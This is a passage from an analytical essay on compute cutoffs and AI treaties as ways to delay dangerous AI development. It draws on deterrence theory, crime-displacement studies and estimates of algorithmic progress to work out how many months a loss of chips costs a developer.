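Some people agree that partial measures fail and conclude that governments should not bother with them. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes this case against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt the construction of data centres. It argues that laboratories would adapt, so even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months, and that Sanders has no plan for using that time. The post suggests he work on policies for job losses instead. It adds that an American moratorium would not slow China, and that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it should be a laboratory with safety researchers in a country with a free press.

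AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes a related argument about treaties. Sceptics say that China could fool any monitoring system available soon, for example by extracting a chip's secret keys or faking its workloads. Secure monitoring may take years to develop, and they conclude that the United States has no choice but to race until it exists.

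Yudkowsky shares these critics' low opinion of half-measures, but he thinks everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence first. The critics think the winner matters, so they think a delay that slows only the more careful side can be worse than no delay. Their advice therefore assumes that the leading developer has a reasonable chance of controlling what it builds. Neither Yudkowsky nor the critics offer much guidance to someone who doubts that assumption and also doubts that a treaty is possible.

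The AI Frontiers article argues that a slowdown can start without perfect verification. It proposes that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to work logs, internal messages and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors would learn many trade secrets, but the article argues that foreign governments can steal most of them anyway. It also argues that inspection alone could support many years of delay, giving the two countries time to develop better technical methods of verification. The proposal still depends on both governments letting the inspectors in and on chip records revealing any large undeclared project.

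### Why imperfect measures may still add up

When there are many projects, one option is to put several imperfect barriers in a row. If each of three barriers stops 70% of projects, and the barriers fail independently, each project has a 2.7% chance of getting past all three. The chance of stopping all ten projects is then about 76%.

However, the barriers will not fail independently. A government that can ignore foreign laws can often buy smuggled chips and hide a data centre too. If one of the ten projects can defeat all three barriers, the chance of stopping all ten is zero, and more barriers of the same kind will not help. Barriers work best together when they fail for different reasons, so a cryptographic chip licence and a whistleblower acting on conscience are a better pair than two sets of customer checks.

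Delay can also give other measures time to stop a project. Scher and colleagues worry that a short breakout time would leave other countries too little time to intervene. Their draft gives a country five days to answer a formal concern, and the other steps in the dispute process take hours or days. If a cutoff held up a defector for two months, governments would have time to inspect, negotiate, impose sanctions and, in the worst case, prepare to use force. Supporters of a near-certain stop therefore also have a reason to want cutoffs, provided a treaty or something like it lets governments use the time.

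Where no such enforcement exists, the value of a delay depends on how soon safety work succeeds, which nobody knows. Suppose researchers are equally likely to find a solution at any moment in the next 30 years, and superintelligence arrives within that period. A six-month delay then raises the chance that the solution comes first by one sixtieth, or 1.7 percentage points. Now suppose that superintelligence would arrive in one year without the delay, and that there is a one-in-five chance the problem is much easier, with a solution equally likely at any moment in the next two years. The gain rises to about six points, most of it from the chance that the problem is easier. So someone who thinks the work will probably take decades can still have good reason to want a six-month delay.

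The easy case might come true if AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues consider relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Because they are uncertain, they plan for a long halt that leaders could end early if safety work went well.

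Partial measures can also make stronger ones possible. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's supplement, argues that governments should start tracking AI chips even if they do not yet believe in the danger, because a later intervention may depend on knowing where the chips are. It also concedes that a research ban would not stop everyone, but warns against letting "the perfect be the enemy of the good", since researchers working illegally and without respectable colleagues would at least make slower progress. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. It says the hard questions are whether particular restraints are feasible and desirable in practice.

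By this standard, preparing for a cutoff is more useful than carrying one out. Contracts that permit a cutoff, records of large customers and agreements among providers would help enforce a later treaty. Carrying out the cutoff may drive a developer to hide its work, which would make such a treaty harder to enforce.

### A stop that also buys time

The MIRI treaty has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a record of solving safety problems over several years and agreement among experts that the methods work. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a monitoring regime cannot last forever, because researchers would eventually find ways to build AI with far fewer resources or someone would get around the ban. They propose using the time to develop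 biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, in the hope that these people could get superintelligence right on the first attempt.

So the treaty, too, is a way of buying time. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years might well be enough. A ban would have to be extremely reliable to last that long. With a 1% chance of failing each year, it would survive eighty years only about 45% of the time. The full eighty years may not be necessary, and a ban with the same annual risk would last twenty years about 82% of the time.

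A cutoff and a treaty therefore differ mainly in how much time they provide. A few months are almost useless for work that takes a generation, such as raising human intelligence. The danger determines which work matters, and Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a superintelligence that nobody can control than for criminals with a capable hacking tool.

### False confidence and political will

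A weak measure might also do harm by making a strong one less likely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that people who had just learned of the danger deserved to hear how bad the situation was, not that a six-month moratorium would fix it. Officials who believe they can always cut off a dangerous project may allow riskier training, or may see no need for a treaty. A government that has already fought the industry over a minor restriction may be unwilling to fight it again.

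Others think that demanding everything at once wastes political support. According to a book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gradualists believe that moderation keeps them on good terms with industry and government, while MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious language and would respond to a plain warning. When the Effective Altruism Forum discussed Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter predicted that the demand would fail and the field would lose its credibility. Another replied that extreme demands may increase support for moderate groups. A third had shown the essay to four friends outside the field. One friend wanted to slow AI development drastically, and another found the essay overwrought but still favoured safeguards. None of this is much evidence about how governments would react.

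An invented example can at least show when the objection would matter. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, while a cutoff alone would lower it to 14.1%, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that relying on cutoffs would rule out a treaty, which is the worst case for cutoffs. If the treaty otherwise had a 50% chance of success, the average risk without cutoffs would be 11%, so relying on them would be a mistake. If its chance were below about one in three, cutoffs would be the better choice.

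Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. Even a small chance of the treaty can be worth more than the cutoff, though their pessimism seems to favour the smaller measure. If defences take 30 years to halve the risk, the cutoff lowers it only to 19.8%, which would not justify giving up even a 2% chance of the treaty.

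## How actors respond to the threat of a cutoff

In the earlier examples, each developer had a fixed chance of giving up. In practice, that chance depends on what the developer hopes to gain and what it thinks it would lose in a cutoff. A developer may also react before anyone cuts it off, for instance by securing other hardware, hiding its work or hurrying to finish.

### Denial, punishment and the marginal actor

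Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it less attractive. The political scientist Glenn Snyder analysed it for military policy in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). His theory, summarised in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the action less likely to succeed, as strong defences do against an invasion. Punishment threatens a response, such as sanctions, that would leave the attacker worse off even if the action succeeded.

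A compute cutoff works mainly by denial, because it takes away something the project needs. A provider could add punishment by withdrawing all its other services, and a government could add fines.

According to *Deterrence theory*, a general reference article, for a threat to work, the chance that the threatener acts, times the harm it would do, must exceed the chance that the forbidden action succeeds, times its benefit. A similar calculation applies to an actor that only just finds a project worthwhile. Suppose a company expects a project to return $120 million at a cost of $100 million, then learns that there is a 20% chance of a cutoff that would cost it $150 million in lost sales, wasted work and penalties. The expected cost of the cutoff is $30 million, which turns an expected gain of $20 million into an expected loss of $10 million, so a company that cares only about the average result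 would drop the project.

Small changes to these invented numbers can reverse the decision.

| Case | Expected result of continuing |
|---|---|
| No threat | $20 million gain |
| 20% chance of a cutoff costing $150 million | $10 million loss |
| The chance is only 10% | $5 million gain |
| A $5 million backup contract reduces the cost of a cutoff to $50 million | $5 million gain |
| The company has already spent $70 million of the $100 million | $60 million gain |

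The threat of a cutoff deters a company less once a project is under way. The company can't recover the money it has already spent, so it weighs the full return against only the remaining costs. A threat therefore deters best if developers know about it before they start.

The threat of a cutoff also deters the company more easily if it has another use for its chips. With no alternative, the company abandons the dangerous project when the chance of a cutoff exceeds about 13%. If a safer version would earn $5 million with no risk of a cutoff, the company switches to it when the chance of a cutoff on the dangerous project reaches 10%. But it will switch only if it trusts the provider not to cut off the safer version.

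A state programme can have far more at stake. Suppose a government values the same capability at $100 billion because it expects a military advantage, and its programme also costs $100 million. The threat that stopped the company lowers the government's expected gain of $99.9 billion by $30 million, which is too little to notice.

The difference is just as large if the cutoff works by denial alone, ending the project with no further penalty for its owner. The company would give up once the chance of being stopped exceeded one in six, while the government would continue until that chance exceeded 99.9%. Only a near-certain stop deters an actor like this government, and a cutoff that merely delays the project deprives it only of the value of the lost months.

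### Threats of sabotage between states

Some strategists think states could deter each other with a more forceful threat. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

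Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the central claim that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a permanent geopolitical advantage. The possible attacks range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. If each side expects the other to sabotage its project, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence alone.

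MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The dangerous step must be impossible without crossing some line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The side making the threat must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must exceed the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must weigh the two before deciding.

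The line that would trigger an attack is hard to set and monitor. Hendrycks suggested that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would clearly cross it. MIRI objects that waiting for this leaves almost no margin for error, and that AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress. A reply posted under another critique, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, defends the proposal, arguing that fully automated research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for outsiders to notice and disrupt it, and that governments could refine the line through talks.

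MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects have continued at a slower pace, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited. It concludes that delay is unlikely to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, so the threat would have to extend beyond the AI project, which would greatly increase the risk of escalation.

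If hacking and bombing can only delay a state's project, losing a rented cluster is even less likely to deter a state. MIRI mentions, however, that governments are often cautious. A high chance of losing a huge investment might put a government off even when the average return looks good. But fear that a rival is about to win could make the same government take risks it would normally avoid.

The threat of sabotage also gives a project reasons to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its projects, promise massive retaliation and deliberately make its progress hard to assess. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq similarly continued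 its nuclear work in secret.

The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article recommends that states wanting stability keep their compute in a few large places, show each other what they use it for, and avoid hardening it against attack. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres, because other countries can observe these steps more easily than a model's abilities. This would bring deterrence closer to the treaty MIRI later drafted, and would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

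### What others learn from a cutoff

A developer is more likely to doubt a provider's willingness to lose the revenue than its ability to switch off the machines. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, studied the same problem for political leaders who want other states to believe them. Leaders can *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they backed down. They can also *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. Both signals persuade because a leader who did not mean them would be reluctant to risk the political damage or spend the money. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal.

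A provider makes it harder for itself to back down if it publishes a rule that it will suspend any customer that starts a very large training run without independent safety tests. If it then ignores a violation, regulators and journalists can point to the broken promise. But the analogy with politics is imperfect, because some of the provider's audience may want it to back down. Its other customers could easily prefer a supplier that never cuts anyone off.

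A provider that turns down a valuable contract loses revenue, which is evidence that it believes its own warning. Heim and Egan (2023) estimated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a training run of 10^26 operations on rented chips would cost at least $350 million. Refusing that much money would be strong evidence. But if another customer is waiting to rent the same chips at the same price, the provider loses very little by refusing, so the refusal is weak evidence.

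Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of signal, *instalment costs* and *reducible costs*. In his experiments, all four kinds could increase credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A provider might therefore be able to signal its intentions without giving up hundreds of millions of dollars, though Quek studied international relations, not cloud contracts.

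Once a cutoff happens, different people learn different things from it:

- **Other providers** learn that a competitor thought the customer was worth losing. They may refuse the customer as well, or see a chance to charge it more.
- **Governments** get a reason to investigate, especially if the provider explains what it saw.
- **The developer's staff** learn that an outside company shares the worries some of them may already have. They may find it easier to object, resign or talk to a regulator, though a public attack on their employer could also make them more loyal.

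Half-hearted enforcement can undo much of this. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks a provider has a 50% chance of noticing a violation and, if it does, a 40% chance of acting on it. The chance of a cutoff is then 20%, and the company gives up the project. It later sees the provider restore a large customer's service after a week, with nothing changed, and lowers its estimate of the chance that the provider will act on a violation it notices to 25%. The chance of a cutoff falls to 12.5%, and the project again has an expected value of $1.25 million.

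The week-long suspension also gave every other customer a reason to arrange a backup. A provider that isn't prepared to keep a customer cut off may therefore do better not to suspend it at all, or to begin with a smaller penalty that it is sure to enforce.

A provider that firmly commits to a cutoff may have to act on poor evidence to protect its reputation. A vaguely worded rule gives the provider more discretion but makes it easier for customers to approach the limit gradually, a problem that also comes up in the dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

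### Keeping a customer in view

Heim and Egan wrote for the US Commerce Department in December 2023, when export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them. They compared how much control a government has over sold and rented chips. Once an exporter has sold a chip, the government has little say in who gets it next and no way to monitor or change how the owner uses it, while a rented chip stays under the provider's control.

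Heim and Egan advised against a general ban on renting compute to Chinese customers because it would drive those customers abroad and encourage China to develop its own capabilities. They wanted providers to identify anyone using compute above a high threshold, but to refuse that much compute only to organisations on the US government's restricted list. Under their scheme, officials could tighten the rules quickly if a serious danger appeared. The scheme built on the 2023 executive order on AI, which the incoming administration revoked in January 2025.

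Under the plan, alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold would warn a provider that a customer was getting close. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks. Providers would also report every six months how much compute each region was renting. A sudden rise in smaller contracts from one country could mean that developers were splitting up large runs, or renting compute for minor tasks to free their own chips for training.

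The provider can lose this information before it cuts anyone off if the threat of a cutoff leads customers to move to their own chips first. Determined actors are the most likely to leave early, since they can afford their own chips and have the most to lose by staying.

A reasonable reply, based largely on facts that Heim and Egan themselves report, is that it is hard to look for tens of thousands of chips quietly. In 2023, renting more than 512 AI accelerators usually required negotiating with the provider, and providers often built clusters to suit a single customer. Fewer than a dozen organisations in the world trained models at the largest scale. A developer that had just lost its cluster would have to approach several of the few possible hosts, each of which would examine such a large deal carefully and could alert a government.

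Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous run by a customer it monitors. If the customer leaves, its search for chips has a 30% chance of exposing the project. If the search doesn't expose it, there is a 10% chance that someone discovers it later. The total chance of discovery falls to 37%. The search would have to expose the project about 56% of the time to keep the total at 60%.

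Better cooperation among providers would raise that figure. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic technique called *private set intersection*, which lets companies find the names that appear on all their lists without revealing the rest. A provider could use it to learn that a customer just under the threshold was also renting large amounts of compute elsewhere. They also recommend asking who ultimately owns each customer, since an expelled developer could return through a shell company. Neither measure helps once the developer has its own data centre. A government may be able to detect the developer's initial search for compute, but if it fails to, it may not get another chance for a long time.

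### Whether restricted activity simply moves

Criminologists have long studied whether people who cannot commit a crime in one place just commit it somewhere else. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, which makes crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting, for instance with better locks. From a collection of more than 200 evaluations, they used the 102 that gave some information about side effects. Two reviewers independently judged whether each of the 574 observations in these evaluations was consistent with displacement or its opposite.

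They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found a *diffusion of benefits*, meaning that crime also fell at places or against targets that the measure did not cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement between areas with the original reduction in crime. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction. The percentages count observations, so they do not mean that 26% of the prevented crimes happened somewhere else.

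These figures are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, warns that many of the studies were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions and that a few gave no data for their claims. Most studies checked whether crime had moved to nearby areas, but few checked whether offenders had waited for a better time or chosen other targets. Researchers also know little about moves over longer distances.

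Much of the crime does not move elsewhere, plausibly because looking for a new target takes effort and offenders know less about the risks there. In interviews that the criminologists Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. A measure can also reduce crime beyond the area it covers, because offenders overestimate how far it reaches. A cutoff could similarly deter customers of other providers if they assumed that their own provider would do the same.

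The evidence from crime studies suggests that marginal actors will often give up, but it provides much less support for using a cutoff against a determined actor. A burglar can usually abandon one house without losing much, but an AI company may have staked its future on a single project. Distance also discourages a burglar far more than a developer, which can use a data centre on another continent over a network. The kinds of displacement that matter most for compute, such as moving far away or changing methods, are among those the crime studies covered least.

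Even a little displacement could be serious if the most dangerous projects were the ones that moved. Criminologists call displacement *malign* when the activity that moves does more harm than before, and *benign* when it does less. If nine customers give up and the tenth takes a dangerous project to a host that keeps no records, the cutoff looks excellent on average but may still have increased the total risk.

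### Hurrying to finish first

A developer that expects an interruption may also try to finish its work beforehand. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that compulsory delays can make AI products less safe. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, marked preliminary and incomplete, and it models the release of finished systems rather than the loss of compute.

In the model, two companies develop similar AI systems, which become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets the larger market share, so both release too early. A regulator then makes them wait for a fixed period between announcing a finished system and releasing it, and they cannot change the system during the wait. Qi concludes that they will announce earlier by the length of the waiting period, so the public gets the systems on the same date as before, but with less work done on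 them.

In Qi's numerical example, the first company gets 70% of the market, and system quality rises from 0 towards 1 over time. Without a waiting period, both companies release at a quality of about 0.32. With a waiting period half as long as their original development time, the quality falls to about 0.17 and the harm from each system rises by nearly half.

The reasoning seems to contain a mistake, however. Under Qi's payoff formula, a waiting period of length Δ multiplies every payoff by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), where r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, so it should not change which choice is best. The companies would finish their systems when they otherwise would have and release them later, with their quality unchanged.

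Qi also limits the result to cases with strong competition and an advantage from announcing first. The result disappears if companies can keep improving their systems while they wait, in which case the delay makes the systems better. A compute cutoff falls between a delay that prevents improvement and one that leaves companies free to improve their systems, since work on the model can continue with fewer chips.

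A cutoff can still give a developer a reason to rush, though a different one from the race in Qi's model. The developer keeps whatever it completes before it loses access to the chips, so several weeks' warning may lead it to skip safety tests and put all its compute into finishing the run. The provider can reduce this risk by acting without notice, or by limiting the size of the developer's jobs as soon as it gives notice.

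A minimum quality standard works better than the other policy instruments in Qi's model. A company gains nothing by hurrying if it cannot release a system until the system is good enough. A compute provider could set a similar condition by continuing to serve a developer only if its model passes independent safety tests at each stage. The developer would then have a reason to stay with the provider and make the model safer, provided that the tests were hard to cheat and the provider kept supplying compute as promised.

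## How many months a loss of compute costs

A 90-day training run takes 180 days on half the chips and 900 days on a tenth of them. Finding new hardware and restarting takes additional time, which the figures below exclude.

Hardly any developer would sit through a 900-day run. Methods improve so quickly that it would do better to wait a while and then train with a recipe that needs less compute. The length of the wait depends on two numbers. The developer has 1/k of the compute that the capability needs today, and the required compute falls by a factor g each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^t, and the developer can meet it once g^t equals k. The wait in years is therefore

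t = ln k / ln g

This formula applies to a developer that cannot lengthen its run, for instance because a treaty caps the total number of operations. Other developers can wait less and train for longer. If methods stay fixed once a run has begun, a developer that can do this finishes soonest by starting when the run would take 1/ln g years, or immediately if it would already take less. The table gives the delay in months for both kinds of developer, compared with an uninterrupted 90-day run.

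| g (yearly fall in required compute) | Half the compute, 90-day run | Half the compute, run of any length | A tenth of the compute, 90-day run | A tenth of the compute, run of any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 | 3 | 40 | 24 |
| 3× | 8 | 3 | 25 | 19 |
| 6× | 5 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 10× | 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 16× | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 60× | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Losing half its compute delays a developer by about three months at almost any rate of progress (g), because it can extend the run. Losing nine tenths delays it by seven months to two years, depending heavily on g.

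### How fast the requirement falls

The factor of three a year that Scher and colleagues used for their treaty comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses that estimate as an input.

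Studies that include later phases of training tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the training recipe was the same, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. Across these families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models' scores also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute explained. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

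The 0.168 is the weak point, since it is based on twelve models. The three Llama families give g values of 4, 5 and 20, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of capability levels, it measures how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Its final estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method and got a median of about 10×, but they put the result in an appendix because they thought it unreliable.

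The results for single levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter on the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that some of the trend lines start from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The commenter also thought developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. Even so, the two sides made similar predictions of how far the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in a year, with the post's at 20× and the commenter's at about 13×.

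Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). In it, Anson Ho, who also led the work on the Llama families, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and says his number might change from one day to the next. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives only a range, from 3× to 60×. For a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs and no limit on the length of its run, Ho's interval implies a delay of seven months to two years.

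### Why catching up is faster than leading

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. *Catch-up* progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. *Frontier* progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods would have worked with today's compute.

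Catching up is probably faster for several reasons, most of which *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* lists. Once a capable model exists, others can train smaller models on its outputs (distillation). The first success also shows that the goal is achievable, and some of the methods used usually become known. The first model to reach a level is also often inefficient, so later developers can find easy ways to make theirs more efficient.

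Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed data on 809 models released up to March 2025. They found that higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed for a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in little more than two years, or at least sixfold a year.

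The same loss of hardware should therefore delay a leader longer than a follower. A leader has nobody to copy, so a g of 3 to 6 seems reasonable, and having only a tenth of the compute it needs would delay it by 14 to 19 months. A follower with the same shortfall and a g of 10 to 20 would lose 9 to 11 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which fits fast catch-up better than slow catch-up.

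### New hardware and borrowed methods

The waits calculated so far assume that the developer's hardware stays the same size. If its compute instead grows by a factor h each year, the wait for a run of fixed length becomes ln k / (ln g + ln h). Each year, a constant budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and 1.5 times as much according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If g is 6 and the developer has a tenth of the compute it needs, hardware growth of 1.3× a year shortens the wait from about 15 months to about 13.

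The difference is much bigger if the developer can expand its compute as fast as the leaders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5× a year, and at that rate the wait drops to eight months. A cutoff that takes away a cluster but lets the developer keep buying chips may delay the project only half as long as it seems to.

Copying better methods can bring a further saving all at once. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asks whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. He doubts that it could invent better methods faster, because the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay more for talent. But it can copy their methods, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes,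 within seven months of its release. The leaders can copy too, however, and the laboratory still has to train a model with each new method it learns, which might take another three months.

Distillation helps the laboratory more. Ho thinks it can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities severalfold, though not by the full factor of ten. If the saving is threefold, a tenfold shortfall becomes 3.3-fold, and at a g of 6 the wait falls from 15 months to eight. The MIRI figures already include distilled models, so deducting the saving from them would count it twice.

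Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

The developer also needs access to a better model. If the leading companies keep their best models to themselves, or block the developer's accounts when a provider takes away its chips, it has fewer frontier-model outputs to learn from. This could add months to the delay from the cutoff, with little burden on anyone else, although the developer could still use outputs it has already collected.

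### The compute that goes into experiments

Final training runs account for only a small part of a developer's chip use. Most of the rest goes to testing ideas, generating data and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

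This gives a developer a lot of room to protect its most important run. If the final run needs a tenth of a company's research compute and the company loses half of the total, it can still give the run everything it needs by cutting its experiments by a little over half. That model then arrives on time, and the next one is delayed. The protection is less complete than the percentages suggest, because they are shares of a year's spending, and a big run may occupy most of a company's best cluster while it lasts. The percentages are also based on dollars, not operations. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, it has committed to around $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026. It may divide that compute differently.

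A cutoff early in a project is more likely to slow the developer's progress. With fewer experiments, the developer improves its own methods more slowly, so g falls. As an invented example, suppose g is 6 and half of the progress, measured in logarithms, comes from outside and half from the developer's own experiments. If the cutoff halves the developer's contribution, g drops to about 3.8, and a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs waits 21 months instead of 15.

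It is unclear how much of the progress depends on compute. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Some methods also save more compute at larger scales. Ho reports an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, a developer confined to small runs gains less from the same invention than rivals with larger runs do. But the runs in this experiment were tiny compared with those used to train frontier models.

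A shortage of compute can also push researchers towards methods that use less of it. DeepSeek developed several such methods with far fewer chips than the leading American companies had. But Ho thinks the companies with the most compute have produced more of the important inventions, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

AI systems that do the research themselves could change all these figures. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which better software produces better AI researchers, which improve the software again. If the loop is strong enough, AI could become very powerful very quickly despite a limit on hardware. Ho leans against this because of the need for compute, but gives about a 15% chance to a gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated.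 At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needed would wait less than two and a half months. But it would have to run the AI researchers on the chips it had left, so a deep cutoff might keep the loop from starting.

### Who catches up and who moves ahead

The same progress in methods also helps every other developer, including those with much more compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to a standard accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a more capable model.

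In a simple example, a leader has 100 units of compute, a company has ten and a hobbyist has one. The leader has just enough to reach a dangerous capability today. At a g of 6, the company can reach it in 15 months and the hobbyist in 31. After those 15 months, though, the leader's 100 units can do what would take 1,000 with today's methods, so it is still ahead of the company by a factor of ten. If the leader has also expanded its compute by 5× a year while the company's stayed fixed, it is ahead by a factor of about 80.

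Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and may be able to use their better models, or more copies of them, to defend against people who develop those capabilities later. This is somewhat reassuring if the cutoff hits the company in the example, because the delay gives the leader longer to prepare without shrinking its compute advantage. The leader's extra time and greater compute help much less where attackers have a lasting advantage, or where a better model stops being more useful for a task past a certain point.

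Cutting off the leader has the opposite effect. The leader's progress slows, but the access effect continues for everyone else, and the trailing company still reaches the dangerous level in about 15 months. It might take somewhat longer if it had been relying on the leader's ideas, though frontier developers already publish far less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

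These waits do not apply to a developer that does not have to train the model. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or a thief copies them, anyone with enough hardware to run the model has the capability immediately.

### What the formula leaves out

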